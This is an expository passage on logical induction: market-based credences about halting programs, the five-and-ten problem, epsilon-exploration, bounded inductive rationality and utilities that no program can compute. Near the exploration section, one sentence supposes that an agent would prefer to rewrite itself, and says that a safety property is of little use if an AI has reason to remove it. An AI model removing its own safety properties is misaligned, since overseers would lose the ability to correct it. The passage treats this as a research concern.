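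The hash goal is a harder case because no foreseeable amount of intelligence would help an agent pursue it. It therefore looks like a goal that cannot be usefully combined with high intelligence. Yudkowsky answers that the difficulty lies in the goal, since a person working for the reward would do no better. A critic may suspect that this answer protects the thesis from every counterexample, because one can call any goal intractable when an agent fails at it. But comparing the two kinds of agent could still show that the strong form is false. It would be false if agents that wanted paperclips for their own sake were worse at making them than equally capable agents working for payment. It would also be in doubt if the agents that wanted paperclips for their own sake had special difficulty keeping their goal or building successors that shared it. The hash goal reveals no such difference.

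Whether the wish about M is an exception to the thesis depends on what counts as a goal. Bostrom's condition about decision processes suggests that the wish is not a goal, because it never affects a decision, so the thesis would not cover it. If any way of scoring outcomes counts as a goal, agents of every level of intelligence can have this one and all pursue it equally well, so the thesis is only trivially true of it.

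An agent can want a program M never to halt, alongside other goals, without becoming less capable. Suppose it scores 1 for each paperclip and a further 10 if M never halts. If it assigns probability p to M never halting, the extra term adds 10p to the expected score of every act, so the agent makes paperclips just as it would without the term. An agent whose only goal is that M never halt has no reason to do anything. Bostrom expects agents with a wide range of goals to try to preserve themselves, because surviving usually helps them achieve those goals. This agent lacks that reason, since its survival has no effect on whether M halts.

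## Logical induction, 2016

The lamp agent can act on any credence other than one half, but it still needs a way to produce good credences. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant and colleagues derive one from a market. A credence of 0.7 in a statement means that the reasoner will buy or sell, for 0.70, a share that pays 1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise. If the prices miss a pattern, a trader who notices it can make money. So if no fast trading program can make unlimited money while limiting its losses, the prices must eventually reflect every pattern that such programs can use.

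Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti had defended the ordinary laws of probability in a similar way. Someone whose credences break those laws will accept a set of bets, called a Dutch book, that loses money whatever happens. In mathematics, requiring a reasoner to avoid every Dutch book is too strict. A bookmaker who knows one theorem that the reasoner doesn't can win for certain, so only a logically omniscient reasoner would pass the test. Garrabrant and colleagues keep the test but limit the bookmaker's computing power.

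### The criterion

Four definitions lead up to the criterion.

A deductive process is a program that outputs a finite set of sentences each day and never withdraws any. For example, on day n it might output every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters.

A market is a computable sequence of price lists, one for each day. The price of a sentence on day n is the reasoner's credence in it that day, a number from 0 to 1. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the reasoner to a person filling in a large spreadsheet with a row for every sentence and a column for every day. The spreadsheet separates what the reasoner has already worked out from what it could work out with more time.

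A trader is a sequence of strategies, one for each day, that determine how many shares to buy or sell. The orders may depend on past and current prices, but only continuously, so a tiny change in a price cannot cause a sudden jump in an order. A trader is efficient if some program can write out its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n.

The last definition concerns the value of shares in sentences not yet proved or refuted. A plausible world on day n is any assignment of "true" and "false" to all sentences that respects "and", "or" and "not" and assigns "true" to every sentence the deductive process has output so far. In each plausible world, a trader's holdings have a definite value. A trader exploits the market if its net worth has a lower bound but no upper bound across all days and the worlds plausible on each day.

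The logical induction criterion is that no efficient trader exploits the market. A market that meets it is a logical inductor.

Suppose the market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 0.5, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has risked at most 5 by then and gains 0.5 every day afterward, so it exploits the market.

A trader can also profit from sentences that the axioms never settle. Suppose the axioms prove "A or B" but neither A nor B. A trader buys ten shares of A at 0.20 and ten of B at 0.30, for a total of 5. Once "A or B" is proved, at least one is true in every plausible world, so the holdings are worth at least 10. If the market kept offering those prices, the trader could repeat the purchase forever. The criterion therefore constrains credences in independent sentences, even though no proof ever determines what their shares are worth.

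### Why prices must converge

Suppose the price of "M never halts" kept falling below 0.4 and rising above 0.6. A trader could repeatedly buy one share below 0.4 and sell it above 0.6. It would never have more than 0.4 at risk, and it would gain at least 0.2 in each cycle, so its total gains would have no limit. The criterion rules out unlimited gains from limited risk. The same argument works for any other pair of thresholds, however close together, so the price must converge.

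This simple trader breaks the continuity rule, because its order jumps from nothing to a whole share at 0.4. The full proof by Garrabrant and colleagues uses a trader that acts gradually. With these numbers, it begins to buy when the price falls below 0.45 and owns a whole share by the time the price is below 0.4. It begins to sell above 0.55 and has sold everything once the price passes 0.6. It gains at least 0.1 in each cycle, so its total gain still grows without limit. The cap of one share is also essential, because a trader that bought 10 shares, then 100, then 1,000 in successive cycles might profit every time, but its possible losses would have no limit.

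### The algorithm

To show that logical inductors exist, Garrabrant and colleagues describe a four-part program that sets each day's prices by simulating the traders who might exploit them.

1. **List the traders.** The program goes through all pairs of a Turing machine and a polynomial. On day n it runs the machine for as many steps as the polynomial allows. If the machine outputs a valid strategy in that time, the program uses it, and otherwise that trader does nothing that day. Every trader on the list is efficient because of the time limit, and every efficient trader appears on it somewhere.
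2. **Cap their losses.** For each trader and each whole number b, the program creates a version with a budget of b. It scales down any trade that could take this version's net worth below −b in a plausible world. It needs every budget because it cannot tell in advance how much a successful trader has to risk.
3. **Combine them.** The program adds all these versions into one large trader, the "trading firm". The kth trader joins on day k, and its version with budget b has weight 2<sup>−k−b</sup>. With these weights the firm can never lose more than 2. If any efficient trader exploited the market, the firm would too, because it would own a fixed share of that trader's unlimited gains.
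4. **Find prices at which the firm cannot profit.** The program announces these as the day's credences.

The program can choose prices by looking at the firm's orders even though those orders depend on the prices. Suppose the firm trades only one sentence, and at a price of x it wants to buy 0.7 − x shares, where a negative number means selling. At a price of 0.7 it does nothing. More generally, if the firm's order changes continuously with the price, and the firm would buy at one price and sell at another, there is a price in between at which it does neither. If the firm would buy at every price, the program sets the price to 1, because a share bought for 1 can never make a profit. If it would sell at every price, the program sets the price to 0, where selling can never make a profit.

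With many sentences, the firm's order for each may depend on the prices of all the others. One rule for adjusting the prices raises each by the number of shares the firm would buy at the current prices, or lowers it by the number the firm would sell, while keeping it between 0 and 1. The rule is continuous, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves at least one list of prices unchanged. At those prices the firm buys only shares that cost 1 and sells only shares that cost 0, so it cannot profit in any world.

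A program may not be able to write these prices exactly as fractions, so it searches through lists of fractions until it finds a list at which the firm can gain at most 2<sup>−n</sup> on day n. The firm's total gain over all days is less than 1, so it doesn't exploit the market, and neither does any efficient trader.

Garrabrant and colleagues describe the running time of logical inductors as "abysmal" and do not intend them for practical use. They give no bound on the running time, which they call underspecified because it depends on the order in which the program lists traders and fractions. The last step uses a brute-force search. To check one list of prices, the program goes through every combination of truth values for the sentences traded, which is about a million for 20 sentences and more than 10<sup>30</sup> for 100.

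No program can compute in general how long a logical inductor takes to recognise a theorem. Suppose a program could give, for any sentence and any margin, a day after which the sentence's price stays within that margin of 1 if the sentence is a theorem. An agent could then test any sentence by searching for a proof and, at the same time, for a price that falls outside some margin after the day given for it. The prices of non-theorems settle below 1, as explained below, so one of the searches would always succeed. The agent could therefore decide which sentences are theorems of Peano arithmetic and use this to solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

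### Credences before the proofs arrive

The limits of the prices are coherent in Gaifman's sense. If the price of a theorem settled at 0.9, a trader could wait for the proof and then gain about 0.1 a day. Similarly, the limiting credence that M halts is at least as high as the limiting credence that M halts within 1,000 steps. A program that approximates Demski's lottery prior can also have this property, so the advantage of logical induction lies in how its prices behave before the limit.

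Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but the axioms cannot prove this in general. They do prove it for each individual input n, because someone can run the program on n. That run may take far more than n days, but the credence on day n that the output will be 0, 1 or 2 still approaches 1 as n grows. If it kept falling below 0.9, a trader could buy a share, wait for the run to finish, gain at least 0.1 and then do the same again.

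Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy checking claims that Srinivasa Ramanujan made without proof. After enough of them have turned out to be true, Hardy has reason to trust new ones that he cannot yet prove.

Inductive coherence, the weaker criterion from earlier in 2016, guarantees this for any list of theorems that a fast program can write out. Logical induction extends the guarantee to all linear relations between truth values that such a program can write out. For example, suppose that for each n, exactly three of seven sentences are true, but it is hard to tell which. The sum of the seven credences on day n then approaches 3 as n grows, even if none of them is close to 0 or 1.

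There may be no pattern to find in the digits of π beyond how often each digit occurs. Let the nth sentence state that a certain digit of π is a 7, and let that digit's position grow so quickly with n that nobody could calculate the digit by day n. Suppose also that no fast method, even one that uses the market's prices, can pick out an endless series of these sentences in which the frequency of 7s differs from one in ten. The credence in the nth sentence on day n then approaches 0.1. If it kept returning to 0.08, a trader could buy at that price and gain 0.02 a share on average. The theorem assumes, but does not prove, that the digits are unpredictable in this way.

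Logical inductors are also calibrated in the long run. Among the sentences given a probability near 0.8 on the day assigned to them, the proportion that are true approaches 0.8 if it converges, which it may not. Suppose the sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and one unpredictable digit of π makes all the sentences in a block true or all of them false. A probability of one half for each sentence is sensible, but at the end of a long block, nearly all the sentences so far may be true. A further theorem shows that the probabilities still approach one half in this case, although a simple tally would make them look badly calibrated.

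A logical inductor does not need anyone to choose a class of similar statements for a conjecture, a choice that MacFie found difficult. Each trader can bet on its own class, and traders whose bets pay off have more money to move later prices. But the theorems describe long sequences of sentences, so they don't guarantee a good credence in Goldbach's conjecture on any particular day.

### Credences about its own credences

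Because a program computes the market, arithmetic can express statements about its prices, such as "on day n, the price of A is above 0.7". For large n, a logical inductor's credence in this statement on day n is close to 1 if the price is clearly above 0.7, and close to 0 if it is clearly below.

Gödel's substitution method also gives, for each day n, a sentence that is true exactly if its own price on day n is below 0.8. Traders would buy the sentence if its price were clearly below 0.8, since it would then be true, and sell if the price were clearly above 0.8, since it would then be false. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price approaches 0.8 and ends up so close that no efficient trader can profit by guessing which side it is on. Such sentences are why each trader's orders must vary continuously with prices. If a trader could buy at every price below 0.8 and sell at every other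 price, there would be no price at which it did nothing.

A logical inductor's credence in a sentence also comes to match the credence it expects to have later. If it were clear from the prices that its credence would probably rise by next week, a trader could profit by buying now and selling then. The agent can therefore treat its present credence as its best estimate of what more computation will show, though that computation may still be useful.

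### Why it never becomes certain of an unprovable truth

The limiting credence in an independent sentence is strictly between 0 and 1, a property that Garrabrant and colleagues call non-dogmatism. If the limit were 0, a trader with 1 to spend could exploit the market. It would buy one share in the sentence when the price is at most 1/2, another when it is at most 1/4, another when it is at most 1/8, and so on. It would never spend more than 1 in total, but it would acquire an unlimited number of shares as the price approached 0. The axioms never refute the sentence, so there is always a plausible world in which every share pays 1. Similarly, if the limit were 1, a trader could exploit the market by selling shares.

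The limit is also at least C × 2<sup>−k</sup>, where k is roughly the length of the shortest program that prints the sentence, and C is a positive constant. This guaranteed minimum is therefore higher for simple sentences than for complicated ones. But the theorem does not give a value for C, so it does not provide a numerical minimum for any particular sentence.

Suppose that M never halts but the agent's axioms cannot prove it. A logical inductor's credence that M never halts converges to a value below 1. The halting rule, under which the agent answers "M never halts" until M halts, does better here because its answer is eventually right for every program.

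The criterion nevertheless excludes the halting rule. Treated as a market price, the rule's answer to "M never halts" is 1 on every day until M halts. A trader that sells one share a day at that price can never lose, because a share pays at most 1. In any plausible world where M halts, the trader gains 1 per share sold. The axioms never rule out these worlds, so the trader exploits the market. But M "halts" in them only after a non-standard number of steps, so the trader never actually makes this profit, while the lamp agent's score depends on what M really does.

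The credence can also settle on the wrong side of one half. For the contradiction search for Peano arithmetic, Garrabrant and colleagues note that nothing guarantees a high limiting credence in consistency. For some programs, the credence that they never halt is bound to be very low even though it is true. For each n, let M<sub>n</sub> be a program that calculates the market's prices from day n onward and halts on the first day when the price of "M<sub>n</sub> never halts" is at least 0.01. (It can refer to its own text, as CliqueBot does.)

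1. Suppose that every M<sub>n</sub> halts. The sentences "M<sub>n</sub> never halts" are then all refutable, and a fast program can write them out.
2. For such a sequence, a logical inductor learns to keep its credences low. Once n is large enough, the price of the nth sentence is below 0.01 on day n and on every later day.
3. But M<sub>n</sub> halts only if that price reaches 0.01 on day n or later, so for large n it never halts. This contradicts step 1.
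4. So at least one M<sub>n</sub> never halts, and from day n onward the credence that it never halts is always below 0.01.

An agent that set its lamp by these credences would leave the lamp off forever for this program and score 0 every day. Like the programs in Turing's proof, this one is specific to the method it defeats, but it shows that a logical inductor, unlike the halting rule, does not guarantee that the lamp will end up in the right position for every program.

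### What the agent gains in exchange

The halting rule can take arbitrarily long to correct a mistake. Suppose a fast program gives the agent a new program every day, and the agent must set a separate lamp for each one on the day it arrives and cannot change it later. All the programs halt, but only after running for far too long to observe. An agent that follows the halting rule turns on every lamp and is wrong every time. A logical inductor's credence that the nth program halts approaches 1, so an agent that relies on it is wrong on only finitely many days. In this case, a trader that bet against the halting rule would make a substantial profit.

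| Situation | Halting rule | Logical inductor |
|---|---|---|
| One program that halts | Right once it halts | Credence that it halts approaches 1 |
| One program that provably never halts | Right from the start | Credence that it never halts approaches 1 |
| One program that never halts, but not provably | Right from the start | Credence that it never halts settles strictly between 0 and 1 |
| A new program each day, all halting after very long runs | Wrong every day | Wrong on finitely many days |
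| A new program each day, all provably never halting | Right every day | Wrong on finitely many days |

The last two rows assume that a fast program produces the sequence and that the agent has to answer each day. The agent answers wrongly on a finite number of days, but nobody can say in advance how many.

A logical inductor learns not to expect programs that never halt to do so within a computable time bound, even when the axioms cannot prove that they never halt. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, and a sequence of programs that never halt, the inductor's credence on day n that the nth program halts within f(n) steps approaches 0. Similarly, its credence that Peano arithmetic has no contradiction with a proof of at most f(n) symbols approaches 1, although it never becomes certain that there is no contradiction at all. But if a fast program lists inconsistent theories,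 the inductor's credence that the nth theory is inconsistent approaches 1, even when the shortest contradictions are very long.

A time limit therefore makes a large difference to a goal. If the goal is "the lamp should match whether M halts within f(n) steps", the axioms determine the answer, and a logical inductor can learn patterns in such answers long before anyone could run the programs. If the goal depends on whether M ever halts, the axioms may leave the answer open, and the inductor's credence may then settle anywhere between 0 and 1.

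Keeping some credence in every consistent possibility also lets the agent add axioms. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that conditioning a logical inductor on a sentence consistent with its axioms produces a logical inductor for the enlarged set of axioms. An agent that accepts that Peano arithmetic is consistent can condition on this, and its credence that the contradiction search never halts then approaches 1. The agent still needs other grounds for choosing which axioms to add.

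The credences also cover sentences that the halting rule does not apply to, such as "M halts on every input" or the continuum hypothesis. If ZFC is consistent, a logical inductor that uses its axioms assigns the continuum hypothesis a limiting credence strictly between 0 and 1. This is not evidence that the hypothesis has a truth value.

### Limits of the theory

Garrabrant and colleagues list 17 properties that earlier writers had wanted from a theory of logical uncertainty. They designed their criterion to secure only two of them, computability and resistance to exploitation, but ten others follow from it. The best argument that the criterion captures something about good reasoning is that it implies so many other properties. One property that fails is Gaifman's condition on general statements, which no computable method that is coherent in the limit can satisfy.

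The theorems do not constrain the prices on any particular day. If someone set every price to 0 on day 23, or replaced the first trillion days of prices with nonsense, the market would still be a logical inductor. The delayed halting rule, which ignores its observations for a trillion steps, has the same defect. Meeting the criterion is therefore no reason to trust the credences an agent has when it must act. If a fast program built on the same plan predicted well, something other than the criterion would have to explain its success, such as a good choice of traders.

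A logical inductor also does not focus its computation on particular questions. An agent interested in Goldbach's conjecture cannot direct it to work on related sentences, and it uses computing time on traders and sentences unrelated to the agent's decision. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest an idea they call speculative, in which a separate procedure could allocate the computing and use a partly trained inductor to estimate which facts are likely to be related.

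It is also unclear how well the credences work for questions about what would follow if a theorem were false. In 1993, a mathematician could explain that if Fermat's last theorem were false, there would be elliptic curves of an unexpected kind. Once Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem, any conclusion could be derived from its being false. A logical inductor may have sensible conditional credences before a theorem is proved, but no result guarantees that it will, and after the proof the credence that the theorem is false, on which they depend, goes to 0.

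### Variants and alternatives

The choice of polynomial time is not essential, as the same researchers note in a shorter account, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017). A market that only has to withstand linear-time traders would take less computation but miss more patterns. The sentences need not be mathematical either. Garrabrant and colleagues mention a market in the pixels of a webcam image, which could share its traders with a market in arithmetic and so learn about the physical world and mathematics together.

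Garrabrant and his coauthors hope logical induction will have the kind of influence that Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction has had. Solomonoff's ideal predictor, on which AIXI relies, is not computable, but machine learning often uses its method of combining many predictors and giving more weight to those that have done well. In 2016 it was an open empirical question whether a small market of simple traders, with approximate prices, would learn useful logical patterns in a limited field.

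A different approach starts from arguments about the statement itself. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) continues work by Paul Christiano and colleagues on whether one can formalise heuristic arguments, which make a claim plausible without proving it. Christiano and colleagues presume that two quantities are independent until someone gives an argument that they are not. For example, one might estimate how often n and n + 2 are both prime by multiplying the frequencies of primes near each, then correct the estimate because the two numbers are always both odd or both even. The paper contrasts this with logical induction, which gives more weight to methods that have succeeded before. For a single conjecture with no obvious class of similar cases, an estimate based on the structure of the problem seems more useful than a track record. But such an estimate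 depends on which arguments the estimator has considered, and a new argument can change it sharply.

Reflective oracles, which researchers have also used to extend AIXI, are another way to handle self-reference, and *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) is part of the work on them. Such an oracle is computable only in the limit, whereas a program can calculate a logical inductor's prices for every day, though very slowly.

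Recent work has neither replaced logical induction nor removed its main weakness, which is that it gives no computable guarantee of how soon the credence in a theorem will approach 1. *Math for AI safety* (2026) presents logical induction as one answer to a problem with programs such as FairBot, which check only whether they can find a proof within their limit and have no credence to use when they can't. Mercier and colleagues end their paper by asking for a computable probability function that learns logically. A logical inductor meets that description by giving up exact coherence on each finite day. Without a guarantee of how soon it will converge, however, it does not resolve their complaint about credences that are right only in the limit.

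## Choosing actions with logical-inductor credences, from 2016 onward

The lamp agent can calculate its expected score from a logical inductor's credence as it would from any other credence. It does not need a separate credence for each act, because the switch does not affect M.

If the agent makes many such choices, the theorems about credences also constrain its actions. Suppose that each day someone offers it a ticket that pays 10 if a certain remote digit of π is a 7, and that no fast method can predict these digits. The agent's credence that each day's digit is a 7 approaches 0.1, so the expected value of the ticket approaches 1. On all but finitely many days, the agent will therefore buy the ticket if it is priced at 0.50 and refuse it if it is priced at 2.

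### A single decision

The lamp agent may have only one choice to make. Because a market can have arbitrary prices for a trillion days and still be a logical inductor, the criterion does not constrain the credence on the day of that choice. Two agents that both use logical inductors could have credences of 0.3 and 0.7 in the same sentence and set their lamps differently.

In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) accept that no theory, including their own, can tell people in practice at what odds to bet on Goldbach's conjecture with their colleagues. They require only that an agent learns from a long series of decisions. For example, if the remote binary digits of π are unpredictable, the agent must eventually bet on them at even odds, but not necessarily from the start.

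An agent can still act on the lamp goal in a single decision, because it would expect to do worse if it ignored its credence. But its reason to trust that credence has to come from something other than the logical induction criterion, such as the method's track record.

The stakes determine how accurate the credence has to be. In the original example, credences of 0.6 and 0.9 lead to the same act. Suppose instead that "off" always scores 0, while "on" scores 10 if M never halts and −990 if M halts. The agent should then turn the lamp on only if its credence that M never halts is above 0.99, so an error of one percentage point can reverse the decision.

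### The five-and-ten problem

Choosing is harder when the outcome depends on facts about the agent's own program. For example, *Math for AI safety* suggests using a single price for "the opponent cooperates" in a program game, but this is not enough if the opponent reacts to the agent's choice. The agent has to estimate what would happen if it cooperated and what would happen if it defected, although it will do only one.

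This can go wrong even in a simple choice. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent that wants only money can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. In an informal version of the mistake from the wiki article *5-and-10* (last edited in March 2026), the agent supposes that it takes the $5, remembers that it always takes the larger amount, and concludes that $5 must be more than $10.

Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent program that makes a similar mistake without any error in logic. It has access to its own source code and that of its environment, which pays out whatever amount the agent takes. The agent searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y". If it finds such a proof with x greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

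Let P be the sentence "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0". The agent's axioms can verify the following steps:

1. Suppose P is provable. If the agent searches for long enough, it will find a proof that favours the $5 and take the $5.
2. The first half of P is then true, because the environment pays $5.
3. The second half is also true, because logic counts "if A, then B" as true whenever A is false, and the agent does not take the $10.
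4. So if P is provable, P is true.

P is provable by Löb's theorem, which also lets two FairBots cooperate. The agent finds a proof and takes the $5. P is true, but only because the agent avoids the $10. Searching for longer does not help.

The program is slightly contrived, because it takes the $10 only by default. Demski and Garrabrant also consider an agent that looks for any proof of what each act pays and takes the better act. If it tries short proofs first, it quickly finds the straightforward proofs and takes the $10. But an equivalent environment with a more complicated program can make those proofs longer than the misleading one, and the agent then takes the $5 again.

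One remedy, the chicken rule, makes the agent take any act that it can prove it will not take. A short proof shows that taking the $10 pays $10. Together with a proof that taking it pays $0, this would prove that the agent does not take the $10. The rule would then make the agent take it, and the proved statement would be false, so sound axioms cannot prove both payoffs.

Adding uncertainty about the agent's hardware lets it assign a value to an action it almost never takes, but that value can be a poor guide to what would happen if it chose the action. In an example that Demski and Garrabrant use, an agent almost always goes left and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects going right to be disastrous because it would be malfunctioning if it did.

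### Credences about acts the agent never takes

An agent that uses credences instead of proofs can compare its expected payoffs conditional on taking each bill. Its credence in B given A is its credence in "A and B" divided by its credence in A. If the agent is certain that it will not take the $10, conditioning on taking it requires dividing zero by zero. If its credence in taking the $10 is 0.0001, the division is possible, but its credence in "I take the $10 and get $10" can be anything from 0 to 0.0001, so its credence in getting $10 given that it takes the $10 can be anything from 0 to 1.

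Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, showed that this can mislead an agent that uses a logical inductor. The agent faces the same choice every day and takes the $5 only if its conditional expectation for the $5 is higher. With at least one logical inductor, the agent ends up taking the $5.

In Garrabrant's construction, one trader starts with most of the money in the market. This trader bets that the agent will get $5 if it takes the $5 bill, and nothing if it takes the $10 bill. Each bet is conditional, so the market cancels it if the agent takes the other bill. The agent believes the resulting prices and takes the $5. The trader's first bet was accurate and the market cancels the second, so the trader loses nothing and can make the same bets the next day. Traders who know that the $10 bill is worth $10 cannot profit from their knowledge, because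 the market cancels their bets on it too.

The lamp agent avoids this problem only because it uses the same credence for both acts. If it calculated a separate credence that M never halts conditional on each switch position, the same kind of trader could distort the credence for the position it never chose.

### What exploration repairs and what it costs

Garrabrant considers an agent that uses epsilon-exploration, which means it takes an act whenever its current credence that it will do so is below a small number ε. With an ε of 0.01, it takes the $10 on about one day in a hundred even if it expects to get nothing. On those days the rich trader's bet goes ahead and loses, and other traders can make money by correcting the price. The agent learns to take the $10 on all but a fraction of days no larger than ε.

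An agent that always explores at this rate takes the $5 on 1% of days, which costs it five cents a day on average. Exploration is much more harmful if one of the acts is disastrous, because the agent would take that act about ten times in 1,000 decisions.

Exploration can also mislead the agent, because taking an action unpredictably may have different results from taking it regularly. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an applicant for a security guard job faces an interviewer who can read the applicant's source code. The interviewer may overlook a rare random theft but would not hire an applicant who steals as a matter of policy.

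In Garrabrant's numerical version, the agent receives the bill it takes plus $100 times the inductor's credence that it will take the $5. An agent that takes the $5 on 99% of days gets about $104 a day, while one that takes the $10 on 99% of days gets about $11. But on any given day the credence is already fixed, so when the agent explores, it finds that taking the $10 gets it $5 more. It therefore learns to take the $10 and misses out on most of the money it could get.

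A second problem arises when the agent knows a random bit that a powerful predictor does not. If the bit is 1, the agent receives an extra $100 times the predictor's credence that it would take the $5 if the bit were 0. The best policy is to take the $5 when the bit is 0 and the $10 when it is 1. With accurate predictions, this pays $5 half the time and $110 half the time, or $57.50 on average. The agent instead learns to take the $10 every time, and so gets only $10, because when the bit is 0 it gains nothing from the bonus paid when the bit is 1.

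An updateless agent would choose the better policy from its prior credences. An agent that uses a logical inductor has no suitable prior to return to, since the inductor's early credences may be nonsense. Before it learns the bit, this agent would prefer to rewrite itself to follow the better policy. Demski and colleagues study this kind of stability because a safety property is of little use if an AI system has a reason to remove it.

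### Bounded inductive rationality

Oesterheld and colleagues avoid conditional credences by judging advice only when the agent follows it. In each of a series of decisions, the agent chooses an option, estimates its reward and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. The theory assigns no reward to options the agent did not choose.

A hypothesis is a method that recommends an option in each round and promises a reward for it. The agent considers a whole class of these, such as all hypotheses that a program can compute within a certain time. It rejects a hypothesis in any round in which the hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate. A boundedly rational inductive agent must meet two requirements:

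1. Its estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average in the limit.
2. If it rejects a hypothesis infinitely often, it must have tested the hypothesis by following its recommendations, and the rewards in these tests must have fallen short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

For example, if a hypothesis predicts a reward of 0.8 and its tests yield 0.5 on average, the total shortfall grows by about 0.3 per test. The agent may keep rejecting the hypothesis but must also keep testing it.

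The main theorem is that such agents exist for any series of decisions and need only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses they consider. Oesterheld and colleagues construct one by holding an auction in every round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the amount of money it has. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and receives the reward the agent earns. Hypotheses that promise too much lose their money. Each also receives a small allowance, so it can always eventually pay for another test, but the total allowance per round shrinks towards zero.

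In the five-and-ten problem, suppose the $10 is worth 1 and the $5 is worth 0.5. The hypothesis "take the $10 and expect 1" predicts correctly in every test, so the agent can reject it only finitely often. From some round on, the agent's estimate is always 1. To avoid overestimating, the agent has to earn close to 1 on average, so it must take the $10 in all but a vanishing share of rounds, even if it starts with a false belief about the $10.

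The same method works for bets on π. Suppose that in round t the agent can take either a known amount x or the value of the 2<sup>t</sup>th binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1. The known amount may change from round to round.

- The hypothesis "take x and expect x" always keeps its promise, so the agent's estimate must eventually be at least x.
- The hypothesis "take the digit and expect 0.49" does better than it promises if the digits are unpredictable, because its tests pay 0.5 on average. The agent's estimate must eventually be at least 0.49 and, by the same argument, at least any other number below one half.
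- The agent must therefore earn at least the larger of x and one half on average. It can do so only by taking the digit when x is below one half and the known amount when x is above one half, in all but a vanishing share of rounds.

In another example, an agent chooses between a certain reward of one half and an option that gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the certain reward, and 0 otherwise. The problem has no consistent solution for a logically omniscient agent that does not randomise, because whichever option it knows it will choose, the other is better. A boundedly rational inductive agent learns to take the certain half, because the other option gives 0 whenever the agent takes it.

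The agent still loses reward by testing, but the total loss grows slowly. In one schedule of allowances that Oesterheld and colleagues suggest, the hypotheses together receive less than 24 units in the first million rounds, so the agent's estimates can exceed its rewards by at most that much in total. An agent that explored a worthless act 1% of the time would take it about 10,000 times over the same period. The schedule is a large improvement if mistakes are small and reversible, but a single test can still be catastrophic. The theory also considers only the reward in the current round.

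Oesterheld and colleagues also prove a folk theorem, a result showing that many outcomes are possible in a repeated game. For any mixture of outcomes that gives each player more than it can guarantee itself with a fixed act, some pair of these agents, playing the same game every round, comes as close to that mixture as desired. Conversely, each agent earns at least its guaranteed amount in the limit, provided that it considers some very simple hypotheses.

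In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used earlier, a player can guarantee 1 by defecting, and mutual cooperation gives each player 2. Two agents can therefore learn to cooperate, even though each cares only about the current round and neither has to read the other's program. But the theorem also allows almost constant defection. If both agents defect in 99% of rounds and cooperate in the rest, each averages 1.01 per round, which still satisfies the condition.

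*Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (2025) places this theory and logical induction in a longer tradition of using markets to model agents with limited computing power. Oesterheld and colleagues conjecture that a logical inductor combined with pseudo-random choices could be used to build one of their agents. But they do not want to require randomisation, and they leave open whether one can strengthen their criterion to also guarantee coherent credences.

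### Goals whose success the agent never observes

These agents learn from rewards, but the lamp agent may never learn its score. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024), in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, point out that in earlier examples of decisions under logical uncertainty, the payoff arrives at a fixed time. They ask how a market could trade in sentences such as "M halts on every input", which no finite calculation can confirm or refute.

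Paying according to the evidence so far does not work in general. For example, the sentence "some number is at least as large as every number" is false, but it looks true if a market checks only the numbers up to 100, because 100 is at least as large as all of them. The same happens at every higher limit. A cleverer formula would not solve the problem for "M halts on every input". If its payments always approached 1 for true sentences and 0 for false ones, they would give a guessing rule that is eventually right for every program, and no such rule can exist.

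Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh instead turn each share into a game between its owner and an opponent. For "M halts on every input", the opponent names a finite set of inputs, and the owner then names a number of steps for each. The share pays 1 if M halts on every named input within its number of steps. For "M runs forever on some input", the owner first names a finite set of inputs, and the opponent then chooses how long to run M on them. The share pays 1 if M is still running on at least one of them.

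Every game ends with a calculation that someone can carry out, but the price now reflects the trader's ability to produce an example rather than their credence in the sentence. A trader who is sure that M runs forever on some input, but has no idea which, should pay very little for the share. This is similar to constructivism, the view that proving something exists requires a way to find it. The lamp agent needs only the credence, because its score depends only on whether the sentence is true.

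Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh also criticise logical induction for taking a set of axioms as given. They would prefer a market in which axioms become trusted by helping traders make money. Such a market could give an agent grounds for adopting new axioms, but only to the extent that they help it win games that end.

### Utility without a computable utility function

A utility function that depends on whether M halts is uncomputable in general, so requiring utility functions to be computable would seem to rule out the lamp goal. Demski argues against this requirement in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020). Demski rejects the combined view that an agent's beliefs are about complete physical worlds, that its utility is a function of these worlds, and that a program can calculate this function to any desired precision.

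Demski's example is an agent that scores 10 if it ever pushes a button and −10 if it never does. A program that reads the history day by day can output 10 when it finds a push. But if the agent never pushes the button, the program can never safely output −10, so no program can compute the utility of every history.

The agent can still calculate expected utility. Suppose it assigns probability 1/2 to never pushing the button, 1/4 to pushing it on the first day, 1/8 to the second day, and so on. The expected utility starts at 0. After one day without a push, the probability that the agent will ever push the button falls to 1/3, and the expected utility falls to about −3.3. After three days, the probability is 1/9 and the expected utility is about −7.8. Since pushing the button now is worth 10 for certain, the agent should push it immediately.

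Demski therefore proposes assigning expected utilities directly to events that the agent can think about, without first defining the utility of complete worlds. This builds on Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker's framework, in which an event's value must equal the average value of the ways it could happen, weighted by their probabilities. In the version based on logical induction, the agent treats utility as an uncertain quantity, and its estimates only need to be hard to exploit. The lamp agent already works this way, because it uses its credence that M never halts, without having to calculate its score.

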